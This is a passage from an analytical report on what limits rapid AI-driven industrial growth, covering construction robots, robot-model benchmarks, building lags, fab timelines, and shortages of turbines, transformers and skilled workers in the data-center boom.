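| Carrying concrete by cable crane, Asuwagawa | Slower and less accurate than a skilled operator | One operator per crane | Japanese land ministry |
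| Pumping grout into foundations, Ukawa | About 1.5 times the output per worker in a two-month trial | Remote operators | Japanese land ministry |

The ministry's figures come from project offices and contractors, and some are hard to reconcile with other reports. Asai wrote that the stepped forms took a fifth less time to move, which doesn't fit a fivefold gain unless he meant they took a fifth of the time.

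Automation helped least where a person was already operating a powerful machine. Automating the Naruse tower crane saved about 30 seconds per cycle, according to DRONE.jp. Automation helped most with the forms, where the builders replaced both the crane and the handwork with a purpose-built lifting device.

Automating concrete work as a whole is harder than automating a single crane. In October 2025, contractors at the Shin-Maruyama Dam held their fourth trial of a system that delivers concrete and then compacts it with vibrators, according to the dam's construction office. The compacting machine still couldn't use the concrete's movement to determine where to work.

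### Pipes, machine alignment and commissioning

Installing pipes and cables is difficult for robots because little of the work repeats. An electrician may pull a stiff cable around a corner, find that a duct blocks the planned route, and then connect dozens of small wires inside a cabinet. Some tasks are easier. Hilti's Jaibot drills anchor holes in ceilings, and workshops can weld sections of pipe by machine before delivery, though people generally still join the sections on site.

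Cranes and rollers let a few people move heavy machines into place, but aligning the machines takes more skill. To connect a motor to a pump, for example, a technician measures how far the two shafts are out of line, loosens the motor's bolts, slides thin metal plates under its feet, tightens the bolts and measures again. A laser instrument already takes the measurements and calculates the correction. A robot with a good wrench and gripper could perhaps do the rest, but there is little published evidence of robots doing this on ordinary building sites.

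Commissioning begins with checks that every wire goes to the right place and every pipe holds pressure. Engineers then switch on motors one at a time, calibrate sensors, test the safety systems and run the equipment together. Finally, they make trial products and adjust the process. AI could already help with the control software and work out why a test failed, but someone still has to make physical fixes, such as opening a cabinet to move a wire.

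New automation adds setup work. At Naruse, the contractors had to lay communication cables for the automated tower crane and tune its controls to the site. They needed extra time to install and remove the device for the sloping forms. Partial automation can also leave a small but necessary job for workers. A remote-controlled drilling rig at Asuwagawa could drill about five meters deep before workers had to add rods by hand.

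### Inspection, diagnosis and repair

Robots already do a lot of industrial inspection. Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot walk regular routes through plants, reading gauges and taking thermal images of equipment. Drones photograph dams and wind turbine blades. At Naruse, an electrical measuring cart checked the whole surface, instead of a few samples, to see how well rollers had compacted it, and the builders needed about 70 percent fewer testers.

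Even inspection robots have trouble on rough ground. The ministry's casebook describes a contractor that sent a robot dog into a tunnel to look for loose rock and dangerous gas before people went in. The robot was useful where it could walk, but it couldn't cross very uneven ground.

A thermal image can show that a motor is hot, but diagnosing the fault means working out whether the cause is, for example, a worn bearing, poor alignment or too much load. AI can compare the image with vibration data and the machine's history. This will often be enough to identify the cause, but sometimes a technician will have to take the machine apart.

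Disassembly and repair are the hardest part. A robot that finds a leaking pump has done very little of the work of replacing it, because a technician must still shut valves, drain the pipe, remove bolts that may have rusted, lift out the pump, clean the sealing surfaces and align the new pump.

Repair robots can still do only a narrow range of tasks. On wind turbines, machines from Aerones and Rope Robotics hang from ropes and clean, sand and coat damaged blades. Technicians control them, so nobody has to hang there to do the work. But replacing a turbine's gearbox still takes a crew and usually a large crane.

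Chip plants have even more reason to automate repairs, because an idle machine is expensive. In 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm that a technician wheels up to a chipmaking machine. It installs certain parts, tightens bolts precisely and cleans surfaces. Lam can prepare the robot for these jobs because they recur on many copies of the same machine. An unexpected fault deep inside a lithography machine would be much harder to prepare for.

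A fast-growing economy could avoid some repairs by replacing whole machines when they break. If this raised the share of capital lost each year from 8 to 16 percent, a growth rate of 0.60 a year would fall to 0.52, and the doubling time would rise only from about 1.2 to 1.3 years. Robots would still have to disconnect the old machine and install the new one, but that job could be much the same every time.

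### How general-purpose robots do on unfamiliar tasks

Robots that can do only one prepared job can't do most repairs. The main hope is a general-purpose model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Current tests mostly use household or tabletop tasks, so they give only indirect evidence about factories.

Robots' success rates on benchmark tasks are well below what a plant would need from a worker. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from RoboChallenge, an outside benchmark with 30 tasks on four kinds of real robot. Qwen's model succeeded 45 percent of the time, and the next-best model in the comparison 37 percent. The scores were this low even though the tasks were familiar, since the rules allow developers to train one model per robot on all of that robot's tasks.

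Robots succeed more often on simple tasks. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tested π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on jobs such as putting fruit in a basket and stacking three bowls. It succeeded in 64 of 100 trials, and successful trials took a median of 35 seconds. A modified version took 27 seconds and succeeded 67 times. The paper includes no timed comparison with a person, but most people would surely stack three bowls much faster.

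Changes in surroundings still cause many failures. *WLA³* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 81.9 percent of trials on six trained tasks when researchers changed the lighting, the background or the position of objects. π0.5 succeeded in about 66 percent. If a repair had ten steps and each succeeded 81.9 percent of the time, a robot would complete all ten without an error in 14 percent of attempts. It could retry some failed steps, but not if it had broken a connector.

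In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the developers' own model had a success rate of 53.9 percent in familiar conditions and 34.3 percent in unfamiliar ones. Another model, DreamZero, finished only about 5 percent of tasks in familiar conditions but scored 34 out of 100 for partial progress. Partial progress is of little use in maintenance because a pump won't run until it is fully assembled.

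Robots also have to act in time. *Roboclock* (2026) contains 60 tasks in which the surroundings keep changing while the model computes its next move. It treats quick response as a separate problem from physical skill and from handling new situations. A model that does well with stationary objects may therefore miss a part on a moving conveyor.

The most encouraging results come from π0.7, a model Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The company claims "first signs" that the model can combine skills it learned separately. According to The Decoder, an industrial robot with two arms succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts to fold T-shirts, although the model had no folding data from that robot. In another test, the model succeeded in using an air fryer 5 percent of the time. After researchers spent half an hour improving the instructions, it succeeded 95 percent of the time. BusinessGhana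 quotes a researcher who says π0.7 can't yet make toast from a single command but can if someone talks it through the steps.

General-purpose robots still work alone for only short periods. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence described tasks lasting more than ten minutes as an advance, which it credited to better memory. One customer that packs orders with an earlier model still has a remote team that steps in when robots fail, though it says the team has less to do. The driverless machines at Naruse ran for more than a day, but engineers had prepared the site for them.

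Many of these results come from the companies or laboratories that built the models. Independent tests are slow because people have to reset the objects after each attempt. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) ran more than 700 real-world trials on each of three tasks. *RoboArena* (2025) reduced bias by having evaluators compare pairs of models without knowing which was which. This ranks the models fairly but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to repair a machine.

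### Whether better control would be enough

Binder thinks robots are limited by their control rather than their hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have later used remote-controlled machines to perform surgery and build underwater structures. He also points out that amputees weld and farm with simple two-fingered hooks. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, an AI with similar judgment should be able to as well.

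Work at a fusion reactor is good evidence that robots can do maintenance. In 1998 operators at JET, a fusion experiment in England, used remote-controlled arms to replace large parts inside the reactor, which was too radioactive for people to enter. But they used special tools on parts designed for remote handling, and they rehearsed the work.

Robot training data offers more direct evidence. For the benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had people control ordinary robot arms through 18 tasks, including some that were long or required precision. They collected 1,800 demonstrations totaling 17.9 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. The arms could therefore do all 18 tasks under human control. The researchers checked every recording for completion, so we can't infer how often the operators failed.

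The T-shirt result also supports Binder's argument, but it shows a limit. Physical Intelligence reports that experienced human operators did about as well as π0.7 when they first tried the task on that robot. People improve with practice, so better control might raise the success rate. But if operators kept failing even after practice, the robot would need better hands or sensors.

The historical examples are weaker evidence about speed and cost. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only when a person couldn't be there. Most amputees who work with a hook also have another hand. A remote-controlled machine normally needs its own operator, which is why Kajima (2023) contrasts its system with disaster work, where there is one operator per machine. AI could remove the cost of the operator, but a robot that took five times as long as a technician would still keep the expensive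 machine it was working on out of use for longer.

A useful test would be to have experienced mechanics repair ordinary industrial equipment by controlling affordable robots, and to compare their time and success rate with the same repairs done by hand. If they did almost as well with the robots, better AI would probably be enough for the robots to do these repairs themselves. Folding shirts or sorting objects on a table doesn't show that a robot can do repairs, because a repair may require much more force and access to places that a camera can't see.

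### Redesigning plants for robots

Today's weak results would also matter less if plants were designed for robots instead of human hands. Binder expects builders to attach tools directly to robot arms and to change processes that now demand dexterity. Designers could also leave room around each machine, use one kind of bolt, and replace loose wires with plugs that fit only one way. Most factories in an industrial explosion would be new, so these changes would seldom require rebuilding old ones.

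Changing a construction method can help far more than teaching a machine to imitate the operator, and dams provide the clearest measured example. At the Asuwagawa dam, contractors automated a cable crane that carries concrete, but it remained slower than a skilled operator. They also installed an enclosed conveyor that carries concrete down a 38-degree slope at the press of a button. The conveyor moved 180 cubic meters an hour, more than twice as much as the crane.

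The way the builders arranged Naruse also made it easier to automate. They kept people and driverless machines in separate areas and let trucks through crossings one at a time. The trucks mostly drove in reverse, which shortened their routes.

Both projects had advantages that a factory might lack. Dam builders repeat the same operation thousands of times in a wide, open space. Kajima and its partners told the visitors from Iwate that they could attempt so much automation only because the project was so large. A chip plant or a refinery contains many different machines packed together, and its designers might have to develop a robot-friendly version of each.

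Redesign can also move work from the site to a supplier. If the supplier delivers a section of a plant with its pipes and wires already in place, the crew on site has only a few connections to make. The supplier still has to install those pipes and wires, but it can do so indoors and repeat the same tasks many times, the conditions in which robots already work best. Someone also has to design the sections to fit together, and a mistake in the design would appear in every copy.

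## Building time and slow processes that more labor cannot shorten

Even if robots could do every job on a building site, a new plant would produce nothing until it was finished. During construction, the steel and machines that went into it could not be used to make more machines, which would slow growth even with free labor.

### How a delay limits growth

Suppose an economy reinvests everything it makes, nothing wears out, and it needs capital equal to k years of output. New capital starts work L years after the economy commits resources to it. If output is Y and grows at a rate g, capital is kY and has to grow by gkY a year. But the capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, which was only Ye^(−gL). Setting the two equal gives

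g × k × e^(gL) = 1

The table shows doubling times for an economy that needs capital equal to a year of its output and for one that needs a tenth as much.

| Lag | Doubling time, k = 1 | Doubling time, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 0.07 years |
| Half a year | 0.99 years | 0.26 years |
| One year | 1.22 years | 0.40 years |
| Two years | 1.63 years | 0.63 years |

With no lag, cutting k tenfold makes growth ten times as fast. With a one-year lag, growth rises only about threefold, from 0.57 to 1.75 a year, because the faster the economy grows, the smaller last year's output is compared with the capital needed now.

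An economy can still double in less time than it takes to build a plant. With k at 0.1 and a one-year lag, it doubles about two and a half times before a plant started today opens. But very short doubling times require short lags as well as cheap capital. To double every month with a three-month lag, an economy would have to run on capital worth five and a half days of its output. The doublings in weeks or days that Forethought considers possible would therefore require building times of weeks as well as cheaper robots and equipment.

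### Binder's estimates of the lag

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the US input-output tables, with separate lags for structures and equipment. The growth rates below assume that plants run day and night and that robots and computers cost as much as expected.

| Average lag for structures | Average lag for equipment | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
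| None | None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Half a year | None | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| None | Half a year | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| One year | None | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| Two years | None | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| Two years | Half a year | 0.46 | 1.5 years |

Waiting for equipment slows growth about as much as waiting for buildings, because each makes up roughly half of the capital in the fastest-growing economy. Putting up buildings faster would therefore help only partly if the machines arrived late.

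Delays matter much less in today's economy than they would in one growing much faster. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, resources put to work immediately could grow almost fivefold in those two years.

Binder argues that materials sit idle for about half the construction time on average, because builders use them gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the concrete poured on the first day sits idle for six months, but the last machine installed is hardly idle. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish structures in three to six months, so the average idle time would be two to three months. With about five weeks for equipment, growth would be roughly 0.70 a year.

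Halving the construction time is reasonable, but delays after the plant is complete shouldn't be halved. If a finished plant spends three months in testing, everything in it waits the full three months. This wait is especially long for chip plants. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

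If a fab takes two and a half years to build and then raises its output steadily for a year and a half, the average wait between spending and output is 1.25 + 0.75, or two years. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because most of the money goes into machines that arrive late in the project. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds fabs, puts the total cost of a fab at more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest.

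### How fast Tesla built in Shanghai

Binder takes six months as the current best practice for building large industrial sites, citing Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which was built in 168 days. But those were working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, which is nearly eight months at five days a week.

The count also ends before production starts. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) describes it as the time from permits to the final electrical work. Photographs published by Caixin Global (2021) indicate that the building was finished in about July 2019 and show workers inspecting the plant's power equipment in September. In October, Tesla reported that it had built the plant in ten months and was ready to start production, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019).

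Tesla was about as quick with its second Shanghai factory, which makes large batteries for the electric grid. It broke ground on May 23, 2024, and began trial production on December 27, according to CarNewsChina's *Satellite images illustrate how Tesla completed Shanghai Megafactory in 7 months* (2025). Regular production started on February 11, almost nine months after groundbreaking, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025).

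These projects show that a company can open a large assembly plant in seven to ten months with human crews. Longer working hours may have helped, but so may quick permits, experienced builders and a simpler design. The car plant cost 65 percent less to build than Tesla's earlier Model 3 production lines, which suggests its design was simpler. The battery factory buys its cells from CATL and BYD, so Tesla didn't have to build the most difficult part of the supply chain.

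Reaching full output took much longer than building the car plant. The plant took more than 30 months to make its first million cars and 387 days to make the second million, according to ClubAlfa. Part of the difference came from later additions to the plant, which began making a second model at the end of 2020.

### The critical path

Some of the tasks in building a plant can't start until others are finished. The longest chain of such tasks, called the critical path, determines when the plant can open, so adding workers to tasks outside it won't bring the date forward.

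Suppose a plant needs two months for foundations, then three for the structure, three to install machines and two for commissioning, for a total of ten months. Meanwhile, another crew spends seven months on the power connection, which is needed for commissioning. Commissioning starts at the end of month eight, a month after the connection is ready, so finishing the connection sooner would not shorten the project.

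Now suppose robots halve the time for foundations, structure and machines from eight months to four. Commissioning still can't begin until the power arrives in month seven, so saving four months of building work opens the plant only one month sooner, after nine months instead of ten. To gain the other three months, the owner would have to speed up the power connection too.

The same limit applies when a single chain contains some work that robots can speed up and some that they can't. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, calculates the new duration by dividing each stage's share of the original time by its speed-up and adding the results. If robots did the work that had taken 70 percent of a project's time four times as fast, and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 0.70/4 + 0.30, or 47.5 percent, of its original time. Faster robots could shorten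 it further, but never below 30 percent, because the remaining work would still take that long.

In one of the paper's scenarios, AI makes chip design four times as fast and checking the design twice as fast. The whole project, from specification to tested chip, becomes only 1.47 times as fast, partly because manufacturing hardly speeds up. The inputs are invented for illustration, but the arithmetic applies to any project whose stages follow one another.

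### Why crowding a site helps less and less

Adding workers to the critical path helps at first, but a room has space for only so many pipefitters, and they may all need the same crane or corridor. If each doubling of the crew lowers output per worker by 20 percent, a ten-month job takes 6.3 months with twice the crew, 3.9 with four times and 2.4 with eight times. The first doubling saves almost four months, and the third saves only a month and a half.

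The job also takes nearly twice as many labor hours with the largest crew. A builder paying human wages would usually stop adding workers well before that point. If robots were cheap, the wasted hours would matter much less, so a robot site could be more crowded than any site today. Eventually, though, another robot would slow the others by more than it contributed.

Working at night adds hours of labor without putting more workers on the site at once. Blaschitz estimates that a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, and he described a very large one in Taiwan that took about 20 months. At 40 hours a week each, about 10,000 people could do 35 million hours of work in that time. The same number of robots, working at the same speed for all 168 hours of the week, could do it in less than five months.

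Robot labor can make industry expand faster than it ever has only if every task is ready as soon as a robot is free, and so far that hasn't been the case. Even with crews working day and night, TSMC's Kumamoto fab took 22 months to open.

The causes of slow construction in other countries are also disputed. Blaschitz said a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, counting permits and design. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. According to Semiconductor Digest, Blaschitz instead emphasized the experience of Taiwan's builders, who can work from drawings that leave out half of the details a Western crew would need.

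*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from groundbreaking to production was 682 days worldwide and 736 in the United States, according to TrendForce. The gap of less than two months suggests that much of the American delay comes before construction starts, although fabs have also become larger since many of those were built. Robots that shared what they learned could quickly spread Taiwanese experience in building fabs, but they would do less to shorten the time before groundbreaking.

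### Curing, heating, processing and testing

Some steps take time because of physics or chemistry. Concrete, for example, hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water. It typically reaches about two-thirds of its rated strength in a week, and engineers usually test for the full rated strength at 28 days. Builders can often continue after a few days and can shorten the wait with heat or faster-setting cement, usually at a higher cost.

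Furnaces lined with brick have to warm up slowly because the lining expands and can crack. A large glass furnace needs roughly one to two weeks, and a row of coke ovens, which prepare coal for making iron, can need two months or more. A 1,000-hour endurance test takes about six weeks no matter how many robots work on it. Engineers can test many samples at once or use harsher conditions, but harsher conditions may not reproduce the failures of normal use.

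Most of these waits last only weeks each. They could keep an ordinary factory from opening within a month, but they don't explain why so many factories take one to two years to open. Most of that time goes into work, deliveries and waiting for other tasks to finish, and robots with good planning could reduce much of it.

Chips are a harder case. Making a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and can involve up to 1,400 steps, according to EMSNow, and the finished chip can take up to 26 weeks. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites 14 to 20 weeks for wafers made with advanced processes. These figures date from about 2021. Wafers spend part of their production time waiting for a free machine, so a fab with more spare machines could finish each wafer sooner, but it would need more capital for the same output.

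Processing time also slows improvements in yield, the share of chips that work. If engineers change an early step and have to test finished wafers, they wait about 12 weeks for the result, so they can make only about four such changes a year if each builds on the last. Running many experiments at once and testing partly finished wafers both help, and AI could choose better experiments, but some faults appear only in complete chips.

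Faster computing hasn't removed this delay. According to *Between Spark and Silicon*, Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported speeding up the calculation of chip-printing patterns by 40 to 60 times in some cases. The printing machines and the rest of wafer processing did not speed up to match. The paper also cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the output of some fab equipment by about 3 to 5 percent.

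### Prefabrication and building many plants at once

Prefabrication can shorten the critical path, because a supplier can assemble pipes and wiring while the foundations harden. In the ten-month example, if half of the machine installation took place elsewhere during the first five months, the plant could open a month and a half sooner, provided the power connection also sped up. Otherwise the gain would be only one month, because the plant would have to wait for power.

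Simulation could also allow part of commissioning to happen earlier. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", which means testing a detailed computer model of the fab during planning and design. Some faults would still appear only in the real plant.

A company can also put up buildings before it needs them and fill them with machines later. For a fab, this would tie up roughly a quarter of the total cost early but shorten the remaining wait. However, the owner would have to know years ahead what kind of plant to build.

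Building many plants at once raises the amount of new capacity but doesn't shorten the wait for the first. If a plant takes a year to build, ten plants started on the same day all open a year later and produce nothing until then. In the lag formula, the economy already builds as many plants as its output allows. With k at 1 and a two-year lag, the economy has more capital under construction than in operation.

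TSMC (2026) told investors in July that it would build 13 fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. Wei said on the same call that developing a new chip technology, building capacity for it and ramping up production takes five to seven years. In April he had said there were "no shortcuts" when asked about Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips, so he had a reason to emphasize the difficulty. But Kumamoto and the 635 older fabs also suggest that construction alone takes about two years.

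Building in parallel also leaves less time to learn from finished plants. If the number of plants started doubles every year and each takes two years to build, three-quarters of all plants started so far are under construction at any moment. A design fault that appears only in operation could be in every unfinished plant. TSMC avoids part of the wait by converting machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one, but that uses capacity it already has.

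## Equipment and skilled-worker shortages in the AI data-center boom

The AI data-center boom of 2025 and 2026 is a test of what slows an expansion when buyers have plenty of money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, a rate at which spending doubles about every 14 months. The four companies planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, up from the minimum of $640 billion they had planned in January.

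Money was getting tighter by the end of that period. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter, and that Google's parent planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-center companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would take in. But when Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, Fitzgerald reports, it blamed outside firms for delivering data-center capacity late rather than a lack of money.

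### Buildings and their power supply

A data-center building usually takes about two years to build, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Buyers often want a finished site within six months, according to Jim's *Not just Nvidia*, published by Reuters. Some projects have been even faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built a center with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It used a former appliance factory and brought in mobile gas turbines for power, so it didn't have to wait for a new building or a full grid connection. Few other buyers could do the same, because the supply of empty factories and spare turbines is limited.

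Power plants and lines take much longer to build than data centers. In Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom*, Hitachi Energy chief executive Andreas Schierenbeck says a data center takes one to three years to build, while its power supply takes around a decade to develop. His company sells grid equipment and benefits when customers order early, but other sources also describe long waits.

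| What buyers wait for | Latest wait | What suppliers plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | About five years | Increase world capacity from 67 to 102 gigawatts a year by 2030 |
| Large transformers | More than two years, and up to four for the largest | New plants, including one in Mississippi that should start production in 2029 |
| High-voltage switchgear | Several years | More capacity at makers such as ABB and Schneider Electric in India |
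| Memory chips | Prices about ten times higher, with strong demand expected past 2028 | New chip plants, which take years to build |
| Grid connections | Up to two years in some emerging markets, over eight in major developed ones | More than $1.1 trillion of investment by American utilities from 2025 to 2029 |

Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* gives only "multi-year" as the lead time for switchgear, the equipment that switches circuits on and off and protects them from faults. All six Indian equipment makers in Mint's report told investors about supply problems, although one, Cummins India, said it was still meeting customers' schedules.

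The memory figures come from slides by McLarens Aviation, a firm that handles aviation insurance claims, so they are weaker evidence than a chipmaker's order book. A tenfold price increase suggests a severe shortage, and it also means that part of the growth in data-center spending went to higher prices rather than more equipment.

Jim quotes a consultancy's estimates of the waits for grid connections. Some developers try to avoid the wait by generating their own power, but this often requires the same scarce equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that supplies of generating equipment were generally more vulnerable than those of transmission equipment. In its scenarios, disruptions to key generating equipment reduce the capacity available in 2030 by 7 to 31 percent.

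Data centers also take equipment from other buyers. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Yury Dvorkin, lead author of a Johns Hopkins University study, who says utilities have to outbid data-center developers that can pay extra for speed. Data-center growth therefore overstates how fast the whole economy could expand with the same suppliers.

### Why large transformers take years

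Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and both power plants and data centers need them. The Johns Hopkins study found that waits had grown from around six months to more than two years in about four years. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, which found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. Dunlop's *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (2026) attributes the four-year figure to analysts at the accounting firm PwC.

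Demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, a doubling time of a little over three years, and manufacturers could not keep up. An economy that doubled every year would need its transformer makers to sustain growth about three times as fast.

A lack of skilled workers probably causes some of the equipment shortage. Manufacturers typically build large transformers to order, and workers wind much of the copper coil and fit much of the insulation by hand. In July 2026, CoBank, which lends to American electric cooperatives, reported continuing labor shortages in the power sector. If a transformer plant had enough steel, copper and floor space, robots that could wind coils would raise its output.

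But the cores of transformers need a special electrical steel that only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes. Dunlop, a company founder, says in an opinion piece that the mills making this steel are at capacity. If he is right, extra coil winders would soon run out of cores. Other parts may also be in short supply. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, agreed in October 2026 to buy Trench Group for $9 billion, according to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova* (2026). Trench makes coils for substations and bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal case. The purchase gives GE Vernova more control over its supplies but doesn't by itself add production.

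Manufacturers have also been slow to add plants. Hitachi Energy is building a $528 million transformer factory in Mississippi, more than twice the size of its existing one nearby. It planned to start construction in late 2026 and production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). If the company had decided to build when demand began to rise, the plant might be running now.

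Estimates of the transformer shortage vary a lot. Wood Mackenzie put the American shortfall in large power transformers at about 30 percent in 2025. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect a transformer shortfall of nearly 15 percent in 2030 if demand is high. The two estimates probably cover different types of transformer, and new factories may explain some of the difference.

Solid-state transformers, which replace copper windings and bulky magnetic coils with semiconductors, would need fewer coil winders and less core steel but more chips. The bank UBS expects them to reach 40 percent penetration in 2030, according to Jim, though commercial use is only beginning.

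### Why gas turbines take even longer

Mitsubishi Power's Javier Cavada said in July 2026 that delivery times for gas turbines, which burn gas to drive generators, had reached five years (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives backlogs of 116 gigawatts for GE Vernova, 69 for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Together the three companies can build 44 gigawatts a year, about two-thirds of the world's capacity, so filling their 220 gigawatts of orders would also take five years.

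The queue for gas turbines is still growing. GE Vernova's share rose from 100 to 116 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By the end of September it was 122 gigawatts, counting both reservations and firm orders (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova*).

Final assembly isn't the main limit on turbine production. GE Vernova is spending $160 million to increase its output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. That is less than 0.1% of what the four technology companies planned to spend on data centers and other projects in 2026. Siemens Energy already runs its factories around the clock, so running robots there at night wouldn't add much output.

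The worst shortages are in parts. Experts at EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, identified two in Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*. One is rotor forgings, the large pieces of metal that presses shape into a gas turbine's spinning shaft. The other is the blades in the hottest part of the turbine. Manufacturers have even shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades so that crews could continue construction while they waited for the parts.

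Four companies make most Western turbine blades and vanes (fixed blades that direct the gas), according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*. To make the most demanding blades, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mold and cools it slowly from one end, so that the metal forms a single crystal, which resists stretching at high temperatures. The cooling takes time in a special furnace, and adding workers doesn't speed it up.

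People do much of the other work in foundries. Reuters reported in 2022 that castings were labor-intensive to make and that new workers took time to train, according to the forum post *Raytheon*. The aviation industry, which uses similar parts, often from the same suppliers, is losing experience as older workers retire and still takes on too few apprentices, according to McLarens Aviation. But *Why Casting Is the Hidden Bottleneck in Aerospace & Defense* (2026), a company article, argues that casting is harder to speed up than machining, where a firm can add machines, or assembly, where it can add workers.

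A new supplier can't fill the gap quickly. Turbine makers first have to establish that its parts are safe, because a single broken blade can wreck a turbine. The EPRI experts note that quality problems often appear only after parts enter service. They also warn that few companies make large forgings and that many of those companies already supply several turbine makers. If a turbine maker approves one of them as a new supplier, it may only be getting parts that would have gone to a competitor.

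Raw materials seem to matter less. According to the EPRI experts, manufacturers can generally get the metals they need, though at higher prices. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, however, lists special alloys among the industry's concerns, along with blades, forgings, generators and skilled labor.

### Why suppliers hesitate to expand

Turbine makers have good reason to fear building too much. American orders for large gas turbines reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 gigawatts a year over the past two decades, according to S&P Global. Orders last reached this scale during a boom in the early 2000s. BloombergNEF notes that past booms and busts led to plant closures and bankruptcies.

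Buyers may also cancel some of today's turbine orders. In 2025, Mitsubishi Power executive Newsom told Semafor that technology companies were ordering turbines they would not need to secure a place in the queue. His company planned to raise production by about 30 percent, less than current demand would justify, because he thought the two worst outcomes were missing an order and building too much. At the time, no large turbine maker had announced a new factory.

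Some cancellations have already happened. Electrical Contractor cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that companies would probably delay or cancel between a third and a half of the American data centers planned for that year. Equipment shortages cause some of these delays, and canceled projects make suppliers hesitant to expand, so later projects have to wait too.

Turbine suppliers have become more willing to expand since 2025. Mitsubishi now plans to double its capacity through 2028. BloombergNEF expects turbine makers worldwide to add 35 gigawatts of yearly capacity by 2030, with the three largest adding almost all of their share at existing plants. If the increase takes four to five years, capacity is on course to double in roughly seven to eight years, while data-center spending has been on course to double in little more than one. The blade maker Howmet expects its turbine business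 to grow from $1 billion to $2 billion in three to five years, according to Aluminum Market Update, though some of that growth may come from higher prices.

GE Vernova is the clearest case of a supplier that could probably invest more. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects that by the end of 2027 the company will be sold out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Yet he sees no need for more capital to meet current demand beyond the expansion to 30 gigawatts a year already planned for 2030, though he said he wasn't capping output at that level. The company's new contracts are 10 to 20 percent more expensive than a year earlier. A company in that position loses little by making customers wait, especially when its two main competitors also have long queues.

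### Shortages of electricians and other workers

ProLift's *Tech companies need more data centers* reports a US shortage of about 439,000 skilled construction workers, a figure it attributes to Allianz Research, part of an insurance group. ProLift moves and installs heavy equipment, so it gains if customers think people who can do this work are scarce. The figure matches an estimate by Associated Builders and Contractors, an employers' group, of how many extra workers the whole US construction industry would need in 2025, so it is probably not a count of unfilled jobs at data centers.

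The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that electrician jobs would grow by about 9 percent between 2024 and 2034, with about 81,000 openings a year, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupations. These figures suggest strong demand for electricians, but they don't measure a shortage. National totals can also hide local shortages, since a large data center may need thousands of electricians in a county that has only a few hundred.

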